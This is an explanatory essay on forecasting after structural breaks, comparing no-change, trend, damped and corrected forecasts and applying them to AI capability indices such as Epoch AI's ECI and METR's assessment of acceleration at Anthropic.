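In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested the random walk with drift on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer. For each technology, they went back to a past year, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes in log cost, and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. On average, the random walk was more accurate than a regression on time, especially at short horizons.

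Farmer and Lafond also derived how the error should grow. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and the drift comes from m yearly changes, then

expected squared error = K² × (h + h²/m)

The h term comes from future shocks and the h²/m term from the error in the estimated drift. With five years of changes, the two terms are equal at a horizon of five years, and beyond that most of the error comes from the drift estimate. The actual errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to shocks that tend to carry over from one year to the next.

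The same model shows when a trend is worth having at all. The expected squared error of a no-change forecast is b²h² + K²h. Comparing this with the formula above, the random walk with drift wins if

b > K/√m

where b is the size of the yearly change, up or down. The horizon cancels out. The log cost of solar panels fell by about 0.10 a year, with shocks of 0.15. With five yearly changes, K/√m is 0.067, so estimating the drift should help at every horizon. With two changes it is 0.106, and no change is very slightly better.

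The 53 technologies are not a fair sample for choosing between a trend and no change. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, gasoline and nuclear power. A no-change forecast might have done well on those, and a forecaster at the start of each series would not have known which to drop. This matters less for AI, where growth is strong enough to see without a significance test.

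Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept falling as they lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, the longest they examined in detail. Their data include technologies whose trends changed, and they conclude that such breaks are not large and common enough to prevent useful forecasts. But their result averages over many years, most of which did not come right after a break, so it does not show that a long window is best one year after growth has nearly doubled. In the noise-free ECI example, a three-year window gives an error of 4.7 points a year ahead, while a window that starts at the break gives none.

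At horizons beyond 11 years, there was also some sign that costs fell a little more slowly than forecast. Forecasting from a measure of activity instead of time does not seem to help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares time trends with Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units produced. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

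### The case for no change as the default

Nobody can tune a no-change forecast to get a convenient answer, but a forecaster can change a fitted trend, and even reverse it, by choosing a different starting date. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, cite a study in which the same method predicted rising fertility from 5 years of data and falling fertility from 30. They therefore recommend using the longest series of valid and relevant data. That advice is hard to apply after a break, because people will disagree about whether the older data are still relevant.

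The no-change forecast avoids that argument because it uses no old data and doesn't require dating the break. It can still be manipulated through the choice of forecast date. For example, the record was o1-mini's 136.6 the day before o1 came out and 142.7 the day after.

The no-change forecast is also harder to beat than it looks. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, reports Morlidge's finding that half of the forecasts made in several businesses were no better than a no-change forecast. Much business data is noisy and has little trend, so estimating a trend can easily make the forecast worse.

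Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*, argue for a no-change forecast in a field where most experts expect a trend. They argue that global temperature varies irregularly on every time scale, so no change is the right benchmark, and a method should have to beat it before governments act on its forecasts. When they used each year's temperature from 1850 to 2007 as the forecast for later years, the average error was 0.18°C at 20 years and 0.24°C at 50 years, which they considered too small to matter for policy.

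Part of their argument is sensible and applies to AI too. People often wrongly believe that the world has just changed and that the past is no longer a guide. A forecaster who wants to replace an old growth rate with a much higher one after a year of data should have to show that the new rate predicts better than a simple baseline.

### The case against it

As a default belief about AI, though, no change assumes a drastic slowdown. The alternative is to restart the old slope, b, from the latest value. If the new growth rate is r, then ignoring noise, the no-change forecast is off by rh at horizon h, and the restarted slope is off by |r − b|h. No change is therefore more accurate only if growth falls to less than half its old rate. For a series that had been rising by 14 points a year, that means less than 7 points a year.

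The error is also almost always in the same direction, too low. A frontier series cannot fall unless the index is revised, so the latest value is the lowest possible outcome, not a middle estimate. A forecaster who knows this can improve the forecast by adding something, even without knowing exactly how much.

No change is a sensible default over very short periods. Forecasting the median of the possible outcomes minimizes expected absolute error, and the median is the current record if the chance of a new record before the target date is below 50%. New records on the ECI have usually come every few months, so this reasoning may justify a no-change forecast for the next few weeks but not for the next year.

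Armstrong's later work does not support a no-change forecast for a series like this. He and his colleagues first thought of conservatism as forecasting less change when uncertainty is high, but gave up that definition because existing knowledge sometimes implies a large change. Under their new definition, a conservative forecast agrees with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. Their example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer performance roughly every two years. It had lasted for more than half a century and its causes seemed likely to continue, so they say that forecasting a slowdown would *not* be conservative without strong evidence that those causes had changed.

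They recommend moving the forecast heavily toward no change when the trend conflicts with the forces known to act on the series. Dropping the trend in such cases reduced long-horizon errors by 43% on average. An AI series would be such a case if scores were still rising while the spending, computing power and research behind them were shrinking. So far, all three have grown along with the scores.

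No-change forecasts have also done poorly on climate. In *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, Gavin (2007) had already replied to an earlier version of the argument by saying that the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had beaten a no-change model. Green and colleagues' own test partly supports him. They compared no change with the IPCC's projected warming of 0.03°C a year, starting from each year between 1991 and 2007, and the IPCC's errors were 16% smaller on surface temperatures and 5% smaller on satellite data.

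Green and colleagues gave more weight to a test on the years 1851 to 1975, in which the errors of the 0.03°C-a-year trend were more than seven times those of the no-change forecast. But the IPCC had projected that rate for the decades after 1990, when greenhouse gas levels were much higher. Applying it to the nineteenth century is like testing the ECI's growth of 15 points a year on data from before 2024. The test shows that using the wrong slope does harm, but it doesn't establish that using no slope is best. Green and colleagues also forecast that every remaining year of the century would be within 0.5°C of 2008, but 2024 was about 0.7°C warmer.

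### Damping as a compromise

A damped trend, in which the forecast growth fades over time, is a middle option between a no-change forecast and a straight trend. Gardner and McKenzie compared damped and straight trends on 1,001 business, economic and demographic series. One period ahead, the two did about equally well, with average errors of 8.3% for the damped trend and 8.7% for the straight one. Eighteen periods ahead, the damped trend did better, with an average error of 21.7% compared with 24.8%, because the straight trends often overshot.

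The advantage came from series with erratic trends. In a smaller sample of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The fitting procedure damped only about 20% of them, and the two methods were about equally accurate. Another forecasting system damped every series, and its long-horizon forecasts were well below the actual values of the strongly rising ones.

Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, recommends the damped trend as the benchmark for other methods but concedes that it may forecast too little growth in strongly trending series. Gardner interprets the damping parameter φ as a measure of how long trends last, with an average of φ/(1 − φ) periods before the trend changes. That average is nine periods when φ = 0.9 but only one when φ = 0.5, in which case the trend is not worth extending.

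Damping is less of a compromise for the ECI than it seems. If the forecaster estimates φ from the data, a steady rise will give a value near 1, and the forecast will be almost a straight line. If the forecaster instead sets φ to 0.9 per quarter, the forecast for a series growing by 15 points a year can never rise by more than another 34 points. That is a strong claim about AI, and the past scores provide no evidence for it.

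Forecasters also disagree about how much to damp when the relevant history is short, as it is after a break. Armstrong and colleagues advise damping a trend toward zero, or averaging it with the trends of similar series, when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back. If only the data since the break count, a three-year forecast made one year after the break should therefore be well below the new trend line.

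Gardner thinks this is too cautious. When forecasting how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers would redeem, Gardner often found that a merger or rule change had made most of the old data irrelevant, but there were still strong reasons to expect growth. Gardner also doubts the advice to pull a short-term trend back toward a long-term one when the two point in different directions, because every lasting change looks like a short-term departure at first.

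Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, accept conservatism for the average case but argue that no extrapolation method suits every problem. For an AI series soon after a break, the choice of method depends mainly on whether the series has jumped once or begun to grow faster.

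## Telling a one-off jump from a new growth rate

One equation can describe both kinds of break. If the break happens at date c, then

value before c = a + bt

value after c = a + bt + d + g(t − c)

As before, d is the size of the jump and g is the change in yearly growth. In a level shift g is zero, and in a slope change d is zero. The usual test is a two-piece linear fit, in which the analyst assumes no jump, so the two lines must meet at the break. A program tries many break dates, fits the lines for each by least squares, and keeps the date with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared gaps between the scores and the fitted lines.

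A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for the extra parameters:

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of scores and k is the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC is better, and if two BICs differ by x, the evidence for the better model is roughly e^(x/2) to 1.

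Epoch AI used this method to date the ECI's acceleration to April 2024. It took the 17 scores that set a record between December 2021 and November 2025 and tried 5,000 break dates. A straight line has two parameters and a BIC of 50.4. The best line with a bend has four parameters, including the break date, and a lower BIC of 47.0. It rises by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI calculates that the evidence favors the bend by about 5.7 to 1, which is good but not overwhelming.

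### Searching for the date

Choosing the break date after seeing the data makes this kind of evidence look stronger than it is. Random errors always produce some apparent bends, and a search over thousands of dates finds the biggest one.

Epoch AI's bend reduced the RSS by about 42%. If 17 evenly spaced scores followed a straight line with independent random errors, chance alone would produce a reduction at least that large about 0.7% of the time when the analyst named the date in advance, and about 4% of the time when the analyst picked the best date from the middle 80% of the period. The BIC partly corrects for this search by counting the date as a parameter. But the errors in a frontier series are not independent, since a lucky record stands until another model beats it, and that makes false bends more common.

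An analyst can avoid searching for a break date by using the date of a known event, such as the release of the first reasoning models. This doesn't help much if the analyst picked the event because scores rose after it.

Keeping some data out of the fit is a better protection. In the chart of OpenAI's log-perplexity, Cotra and Denain show an internal OpenAI model but do not use it to estimate the sevenfold acceleration since February 2026, so readers can compare the fitted line with a result that did not influence it.

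### How many releases it takes

Even with the right date, a few releases say little about a growth rate. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √S

where S, as before, measures how widely the release dates are spread. The table assumes an error of 2 points and one release every three months. The last column gives the smallest change in yearly growth that a standard 5% test would detect 80% of the time, if the forecaster knew the old growth rate exactly.

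| Releases since the break | Time they span | Standard error of the slope | Detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 5.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 9 months | 3.6 | 10 |
| 5 | 12 months | 2.5 | 7 |
| 7 | 18 months | 1.5 | 4 |

With four releases, an estimated slope of 15 points a year has a 95% interval from about 8 to 22, so the true rate could be anywhere from the old rate of 8 to nearly three times that. A rise from 8 to 15 points a year takes about a year to detect, while a rise from 14 to 28 takes six to nine months because the change is larger relative to the noise.

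More frequent releases reduce the standard error less than a longer wait does. Seven monthly releases, which also span six months, reduce it only from 5.7 to 4.5, while doubling the time between the same number of releases halves it.

A two-piece fit forces the old and new lines to meet at the break. This makes the new slope look much more precise, but only by assuming that there was no jump. If the old line is known, four releases at 3, 6, 9 and 12 months after the break give a standard error of only 1.5 points a year. If the series really jumped by 6 points and kept its old growth rate, the fitted slope would be 8 points a year too high, more than five standard errors from the truth. A small standard error from such a fit is therefore not evidence against a jump.

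Simulated data are useful because the analyst knows whether the growth rate changed. Ho and colleagues built accelerations into artificial scores and found that their framework could detect rapid ones. How soon it can detect one in real models depends, as in the table, on the size of the change, the noise, and how long the new releases span.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI estimated its uncertainty by repeating the whole analysis on random resamples of the data. The 90% interval for the growth rate was 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it. The interval for the ratio of the two rates was 1.3 to 3.1, and for the date of the break it was March 2023 to August 2024. A line with a bend had a lower BIC than a straight line in about 80% of the resamples. The growth rate after the break is therefore fairly well established, but its date is uncertain.

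METR's time horizons show a similar change. By March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had noticed that models released since 2024 seemed to follow a steeper trend. Epoch AI fitted a two-piece trend and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. This supports the ECI result but doesn't independently confirm it, because many of the same models appear in both series. The estimated dates of the two changes are also six months apart.

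The alternative description uses separate lines for reasoning and conventional models, which Epoch AI calls a "reasoning split". In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the conventional line by 6. The reasoning line is based on 13 record-setting models over 21 months, and their scatter around it suggests that the standard error of its slope is only about 0.6 points a year.

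The two descriptions differ less than their dates suggest. The reasoning line starts in September 2024, already above the other line, and the two cross in early February 2024 if extended backward. The bend in a two-piece fit has to fall near that crossing, even if nothing happened until September. The April date is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived.

The data available in late 2025 could not easily rule out a jump, either. The next table shows two more fits to the same 17 scores. One has a single jump when o1 came out. The other has a pause of about a year after GPT-4, when the record hardly moved. In each fit, the growth rate is the same before and after the jump or pause. The last column extends each fit to 3 September 2026.

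| Description | Growth per year | BIC | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 10.9 | 50.4 | 159.5 |
| Bend in April 2024 | 8.3, then 15.5 | 47.0 | 166.6 |
| Jump of 7 points at o1 | 8.8 | 48.2 | 158.7 |
| Pause after GPT-4 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 166.7 |

The BICs of the new-growth-rate model and the one-off-jump model differ by only 1.2, so the evidence for a new growth rate over a jump is less than 2 to 1, but the two models' forecasts differ by 8 points.

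The pause fits best by a wide margin, which counts against the claim that progress accelerated. If there was a pause, AI was already improving at about 16 points a year in 2022, stood still for most of 2023, and then returned to that rate. But the early rate depends on a handful of models with few benchmark results. GPT-3.5, for example, has a 90% interval from 104 to 122. The pause is also another description chosen after looking at the data. Epoch AI says that leaving out models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

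The actual record was 166, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The bend and pause forecasts were both within a point of this, and the jump forecast was 7 points too low. Epoch AI has re-estimated its scores since the original analysis, so differences of a point are not meaningful, but 7 points is far more than the revisions to the leading models' scores. What happened in 2024 was therefore not only a jump. The bend and the pause describe the past differently, but both imply growth of 15 to 16 points a year from then on, so a forecaster did not have to choose between them.

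By the end of April 2025, four reasoning models had set records, and a line through their scores has a slope of 15.6 points a year. With errors of 2 points, the slope's standard error is 4.2, so the old rate of 6 points a year was already doubtful. But this result depends heavily on o1-mini, the weakest of the four. Without it, the slope is 11 and the standard error is 8, so the growth rate could easily have stayed the same. By August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, there were six records, with a slope of 14.0 and a standard error of 2.7. A forecaster could then reject the old rate with some confidence, eleven months after the first reasoning models.

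### Claude Mythos Preview

A second possible break came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe as combining Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The public and internal results share few models and tests, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

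To test for an acceleration, Anthropic used a two-piece fit and divided the slope after the break by the slope before it. The answer depended heavily on the break date:

| Break placed at | Growth before | Growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratio of 4.3 is uncertain because a single later model, Mythos Preview, determines the second slope. Two releases two months apart, each with an error of 2 points, give a slope with a standard error of 17 points a year. Moving the break back to Opus 4.5 adds one model and a few months, which reduces the standard error to about 8. Neither fit can distinguish faster growth from one unusually good model, because both assume that there was no jump.

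The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was more informative. Anthropic published it nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and compared both models with a line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, which rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic considered within the normal error.

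Opus 4.7's result made a general acceleration look less likely but did not rule one out. Nine days is too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to the development of Opus 4.7. The two models may also belong to different product lines, with Mythos Preview the larger and more expensive one. If so, Opus 4.7 shows that the Opus line was still on its old trend in April, but it is of little use for predicting the next Mythos model's result.

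There was also some doubt about the jump itself. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discusses outside estimates that put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's index. This difference could make the same model a break from trend on one index but not on the other.

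### One laboratory's next model and the frontier

Opus 4.7 also shows why a forecaster has to specify the series before choosing a baseline. Suppose that on 7 April one person had to forecast the score of Anthropic's next release, and another the best score of any Anthropic model on the same date. The table shows the errors on Anthropic's index. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

| Baseline on 7 April | Next release (Opus 4.7) | Best Anthropic score on 16 April |
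|---|---|---|
| Old line extended | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| No change from Mythos Preview | −4.5 | 0 |
| Old slope from Mythos Preview | −4.8 | −0.3 |

The old trend line best predicted the next release's score, and starting from the latest value was a mistake. But the old trend line was the worst predictor of the best score to date, because a record stays in place when a weaker model comes out. The usual advice to restart from the latest value after a jump therefore applies to a frontier series, but it applies to a lab's next model only if that model belongs to the same model family as the one that jumped.

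An industry-wide frontier can also hide differences between labs. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), in an entry written after METR's November assessment, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each had one break, at different times. The growth rate of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, which put OpenAI in the lead, so the industry record followed OpenAI's. The growth rate of Anthropic's models did not rise until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled and Anthropic caught up. Someone who saw only the industry record might therefore think that the whole field had accelerated in 2024.

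Epoch AI's scores partly support this account. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year, with no obvious break in 2024. It then rose by 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5's score in June 2026. But Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, scored almost 5 points lower, and the rise from September 2025 to that model is only 16 points a year. Most of the apparent acceleration on the public index comes from one release, so we can't tell from these scores alone whether Anthropic's growth rate changed or its best score made a one-off jump.

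### Progress at Anthropic since October 2025

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 and saw results for models that Anthropic had not released. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

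The internal models matter because they fill the gaps between public releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. But the gap between the newer internal models and the old trend line keeps growing, which a single jump cannot explain. Including these models also raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

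METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. If the faster growth starts ten weeks later, the figure is 1.69.

For a forecaster, the difference between these two readings is modest. METR's line for the period since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year, so the old rate was about 15. Starting from the latest score, the forecasts for one year ahead are:

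| Reading | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|
| Jump only | 15 points |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old rate | 25 points |
| No jump, 1.9 times the old rate | 29 points |

METR's 95% interval corresponds to a range of 23 to 43 points, so uncertainty about the new growth rate matters more than whether there was also a jump.

The internal models also add less information than the same number of unrelated models would. dprkay notes that two of them have the same dates as public models and scores less than 2 points from theirs, and infers that they are earlier or later versions from the same training runs. If so, they share whatever made those runs good or bad, and counting them as separate observations overstates the slope's precision.

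The choice of analysis affects the ratio even more than statistical error does. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, and it is outside the 95% interval. When METR includes models from other developers, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

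METR's overall judgment allows for a wider range than its interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders cannot check some of the evidence behind this judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, have already cited the estimate in moving their forecast for AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to 2027.

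### The public frontier in autumn 2026

If the whole frontier had sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic did, the public ECI should show it by now. GPT-6 Astra's September record of 166 is a useful test, because Epoch AI fitted its trend line to models released up to June. The line gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8, so Astra is less than a point above it. Epoch AI's newer scores may also make Astra look slightly better, since GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, went from 161 in the September data to 162 in Lee's figures.

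If growth had risen to 1.9 times the old rate, or 27 points a year, at the beginning of October 2025, the trend would have climbed from 152.2 to about 177 by early September. At 1.4 times the old rate, or 20 points a year, it would have reached about 170. The record rose only from GPT-5 Pro's 150.3 in October 2025 to 166, which is 17 points a year, with a standard error of about 3. That is compatible with the old rate of 14 points a year and with a moderate acceleration to 20, but hardly with 27.

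The public record therefore still fits the steeper line that began in 2024, with no sign of a second jump or a doubling of the growth rate. This does not contradict METR's estimate, which covers one company, includes unreleased models and uses a different mix of tests. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering by 167 to 164.

Which forecast does better can depend heavily on the mix of tests in an index. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the same model scores 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1. A no-change forecast for OpenAI's models on that index would have been exactly right, in the same month that the ECI record stayed on a trend line rising 14 points a year.

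## Correcting a trend model after a break

After a break, forecasters often adjust their old model because they have too few new scores to fit a new one. Most of the economic theory of such adjustments comes from David Hendry, Michael Clements and Jennifer Castle, who studied why economic models failed in recessions and energy crises.

### Why forecasts fail

Leaving something out of a model does not usually make its forecasts fail. Suppose a series has a mean of μ and also depends on a variable x, with a mean of κ, that the forecaster doesn't know about:

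outcome = μ + β(x − κ) + noise

The forecaster predicts the mean outcome, μ, every time. Leaving x out of the model makes the errors larger, but β(x − κ) averages zero, so they are no worse than the past fit suggested. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows that if β and κ change but μ doesn't, the errors vary more but still average zero. If μ moves to μ*, however, forecasts are off by μ* − μ on average until someone re-estimates the mean. This happens even if the model was correct in every detail before the shift.

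A straight line fitted to capability scores could work for years even though it leaves out computing power, data and research. As long as all of these grew steadily, the slope included their combined effect.

After a shift, a fitted trend keeps returning to its old path. This is easiest to see if one rewrites it as a forecast of the change over the next year:

predicted change = b − (y − L)

The fitted trend predicts the next year's change by taking the old yearly growth and subtracting the latest value's distance above the old line. When o1 came out, the old growth was 6.4 points a year and o1 was 8.4 points above the line, so the predicted change was 6.4 − 8.4 = −2.0 points. Economists call this an equilibrium-correction model because it treats any distance from the line as temporary. After a lasting shift, the distance remains, and the forecasts are wrong in the same direction every time.

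### Correcting the intercept

Intercept correction adds the latest gap between the series and the line to every later forecast:

forecast = L + bh + (y − L) = y + bh

One correction restarts the old slope from the latest value. Forecasters made such corrections long before there was a theory of them. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, recall that economists in the 1960s called them "ad hoc factors" and even "con adjustments". Hendry once criticized a forecaster at the US Federal Reserve for using them, asking why a good model would need adjusting. He later changed his mind and, with Clements, worked out why they help.

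The correction has a cost, because the latest gap contains noise as well as the shift. Suppose that the series has jumped by d, that its noise is independent from one score to the next with standard deviation σ, and that the forecaster knows the old line exactly. Without a correction, the forecast error is the jump plus the noise in the outcome, so

expected squared error = d² + σ²

With the correction, the jump cancels out, but the error now includes the noise in the latest score as well as the noise in the outcome:

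expected squared error = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

The correction therefore pays if d² is greater than σ², which means that the jump is larger than the typical noise.

With noise of 2 points and a jump of 6 points, the uncorrected forecast has a squared error of 36 + 4 = 40 and the corrected forecast has a squared error of 8, so correcting reduces the RMSE from 6.3 points to 2.8. If the jump is only 1 point, the uncorrected squared error is 1 + 4 = 5 and the corrected one is still 8, so correcting raises the RMSE from 2.2 points to 2.8.

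A forecaster can also correct for only part of the gap. If w is the fraction added, the expected squared error is

d²(1 − w)² + σ²(1 + w²)

which is smallest when w = d²/(d² + σ²). For a jump of 6 points this is 0.9, which is nearly a full correction. For a jump of 2 points, equal to the noise, it is one half. The squared error is then 6, while both the full correction and no correction give 8. Nobody knows d in advance, but adding half the gap is a reasonable choice when the gap is hard to tell from noise.

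Averaging the last k gaps reduces the noise to σ²(1 + 1/k), but it helps only if all k gaps come after the jump. If the forecaster averages four gaps and only the latest follows a 6-point jump, the correction misses 4.5 points of the jump and the RMSE is 5.0, compared with 2.8 for using the latest gap alone.

The rule changes if the noise lasts. If ρ is the correlation between the noise in the latest score and the noise in the outcome, the corrected squared error is 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the correction pays when

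d² > σ²(1 − 2ρ)

If ρ is above one half, the correction improves the forecast on average even without a break. In a frontier series, a lucky record stands until another model beats it, so ρ is probably high over a few months. This makes the case for correcting an AI trend stronger than the simple rule suggests.

### The same recession with and without a shift

Castle and colleagues tested the correction on British data from around the Great Recession. They forecast annual GDP growth one quarter ahead from 2008 to mid-2011, and the unemployment rate one year ahead from 2009 to 2014. The GDP models in the table predict growth from its own past values, and the unemployment models also use interest rates, inflation and growth. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points.

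| Series and model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1.65 | 0.98 |
| GDP growth, with terms for past breaks | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| Unemployment | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Unemployment, with terms for past breaks | 0.79 | 1.13 |

GDP growth fell sharply in 2008, and the correction reduced the simpler model's error by 40%. Unemployment did not shift as such a large fall in output would normally imply, and the correction raised the errors by 22% and 43%. When there is no shift, the variance rule implies a 41% increase, since √2 is about 1.41. The observed increases were roughly in line with that figure, though six forecasts are too few to confirm it.

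Both tests cover the same recession. A forecaster who knew only that a huge shock had hit the economy could not have told which of the two series needed correcting. The same applies to a new AI training method, which might shift one benchmark and leave another on its old trend.

### Differencing

Another remedy is to forecast the change in a series instead of its level. For a straight trend, this means adding the old growth to the latest value each time, which gives the same forecast as a full intercept correction. A lasting shift then causes only a single error. A forecaster can also difference the series twice, by assuming that the next change will equal the last one.

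The table shows the errors that four successive one-quarter-ahead forecasts would have without noise. In one example the series jumps by 6 points, and in the other its growth rises by 7 points a year, or 1.75 points a quarter. The last column gives the squared error that noise alone would cause.

| Method | Errors after a jump | Errors after faster growth | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old line | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1.75, 3.5, 5.25, 7 | σ² |
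| Differenced once | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75 | 2σ² |
| Differenced twice | 6, −6, 0, 0 | 1.75, 0, 0, 0 | 6σ² |

Differencing once removes the lasting error after a jump, but not after a change in growth. Differencing twice removes it in both cases, but triples the squared error from noise one step ahead. It also makes a second large error after a jump, because it forecasts another jump. The error from noise grows quickly at longer horizons. With quarterly scores, a twice-differenced forecast for a year ahead has an expected squared error of 42σ² from noise alone, or an RMSE of about 13 points if σ is 2 points.

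Castle and colleagues describe such methods as insurance because they add variance to forecasts in every period but help after a shift. A forecaster can apply them to an existing model. One of their GDP models, which used past growth, inflation and interest rates, had an RMSE of 2.04 points. When they differenced it without re-estimating anything, the RMSE fell to 1.14.

### How much history to use

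A cheaper way to let the growth rate adapt is to average it over a longer period. If the forecaster takes average growth over the last m years and adds it to the latest value, the squared error from noise at horizon h is

σ² × [1 + (1 + h/m)² + (h/m)²]

A longer window reduces the noise but includes growth from before the break. The next table gives the RMSE from both effects combined, for one-year-ahead forecasts made one year after a break. The scores are again quarterly, with noise of 2 points, and all the forecasts start from the latest value.

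| Growth rate used | Growth rose by 7 points a year | Jump of 6 points only |
|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Last year | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Last two years | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Last three years | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Average of the one-, two- and three-year rates | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Old slope | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Halfway between the old slope and last year's growth | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Averaging across three windows works best after a change in growth and reasonably well after a jump, so a forecaster who cannot tell which kind of break occurred loses little accuracy by averaging.

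Studies with far more data reach a similar conclusion. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, simulated series of 150 observations with a single break at observation 110 and forecast each one step ahead from observation 100 onward. They compared several ways of giving old data less weight:

- A rolling window uses only the latest 20 or 60 observations.
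- Exponential weights shrink by a fixed percentage with each step back in time.
- Window averaging makes a separate forecast from every possible starting date and averages them all.
- Monitoring tests for a break after every observation and, once it finds one, gradually switches to the data since then.

The table gives the RMSE for intercept breaks of different sizes, divided by the RMSE from weighting all the data equally. A value below 1 is an improvement.

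| Method | No break | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 1.2 | Shift of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window of 20 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Rolling window of 60 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Exponential weights, fast decay | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Exponential weights, slow decay | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Window averaging | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Monitoring (faster switch) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

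Fast exponential weights reduce the error by 42% after the largest shift but increase it by 25% when there has been no shift, because they use so little data. If the weights shrink by a fraction λ at each step, the weighted average is as precise as a plain average of (2 − λ)/λ observations. That is 39 observations for the slow decay of 5% and 9 for a decay of 20%, the middle of the three rates used in the fast version.

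Window averaging raises the error by 1% when there is no break and still removes about a quarter of it after the largest break. Monitoring is even safer but reduces the error little, partly because the test takes time to detect a break. Eklund and colleagues therefore prefer methods that work without detecting breaks, though they find no method best in every case. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast combination across estimation windows*, found that averaging over windows gave lower bias and RMSE than a single window for all but the smallest breaks. It also beat some competing methods on weekly returns of 20 stock index futures.

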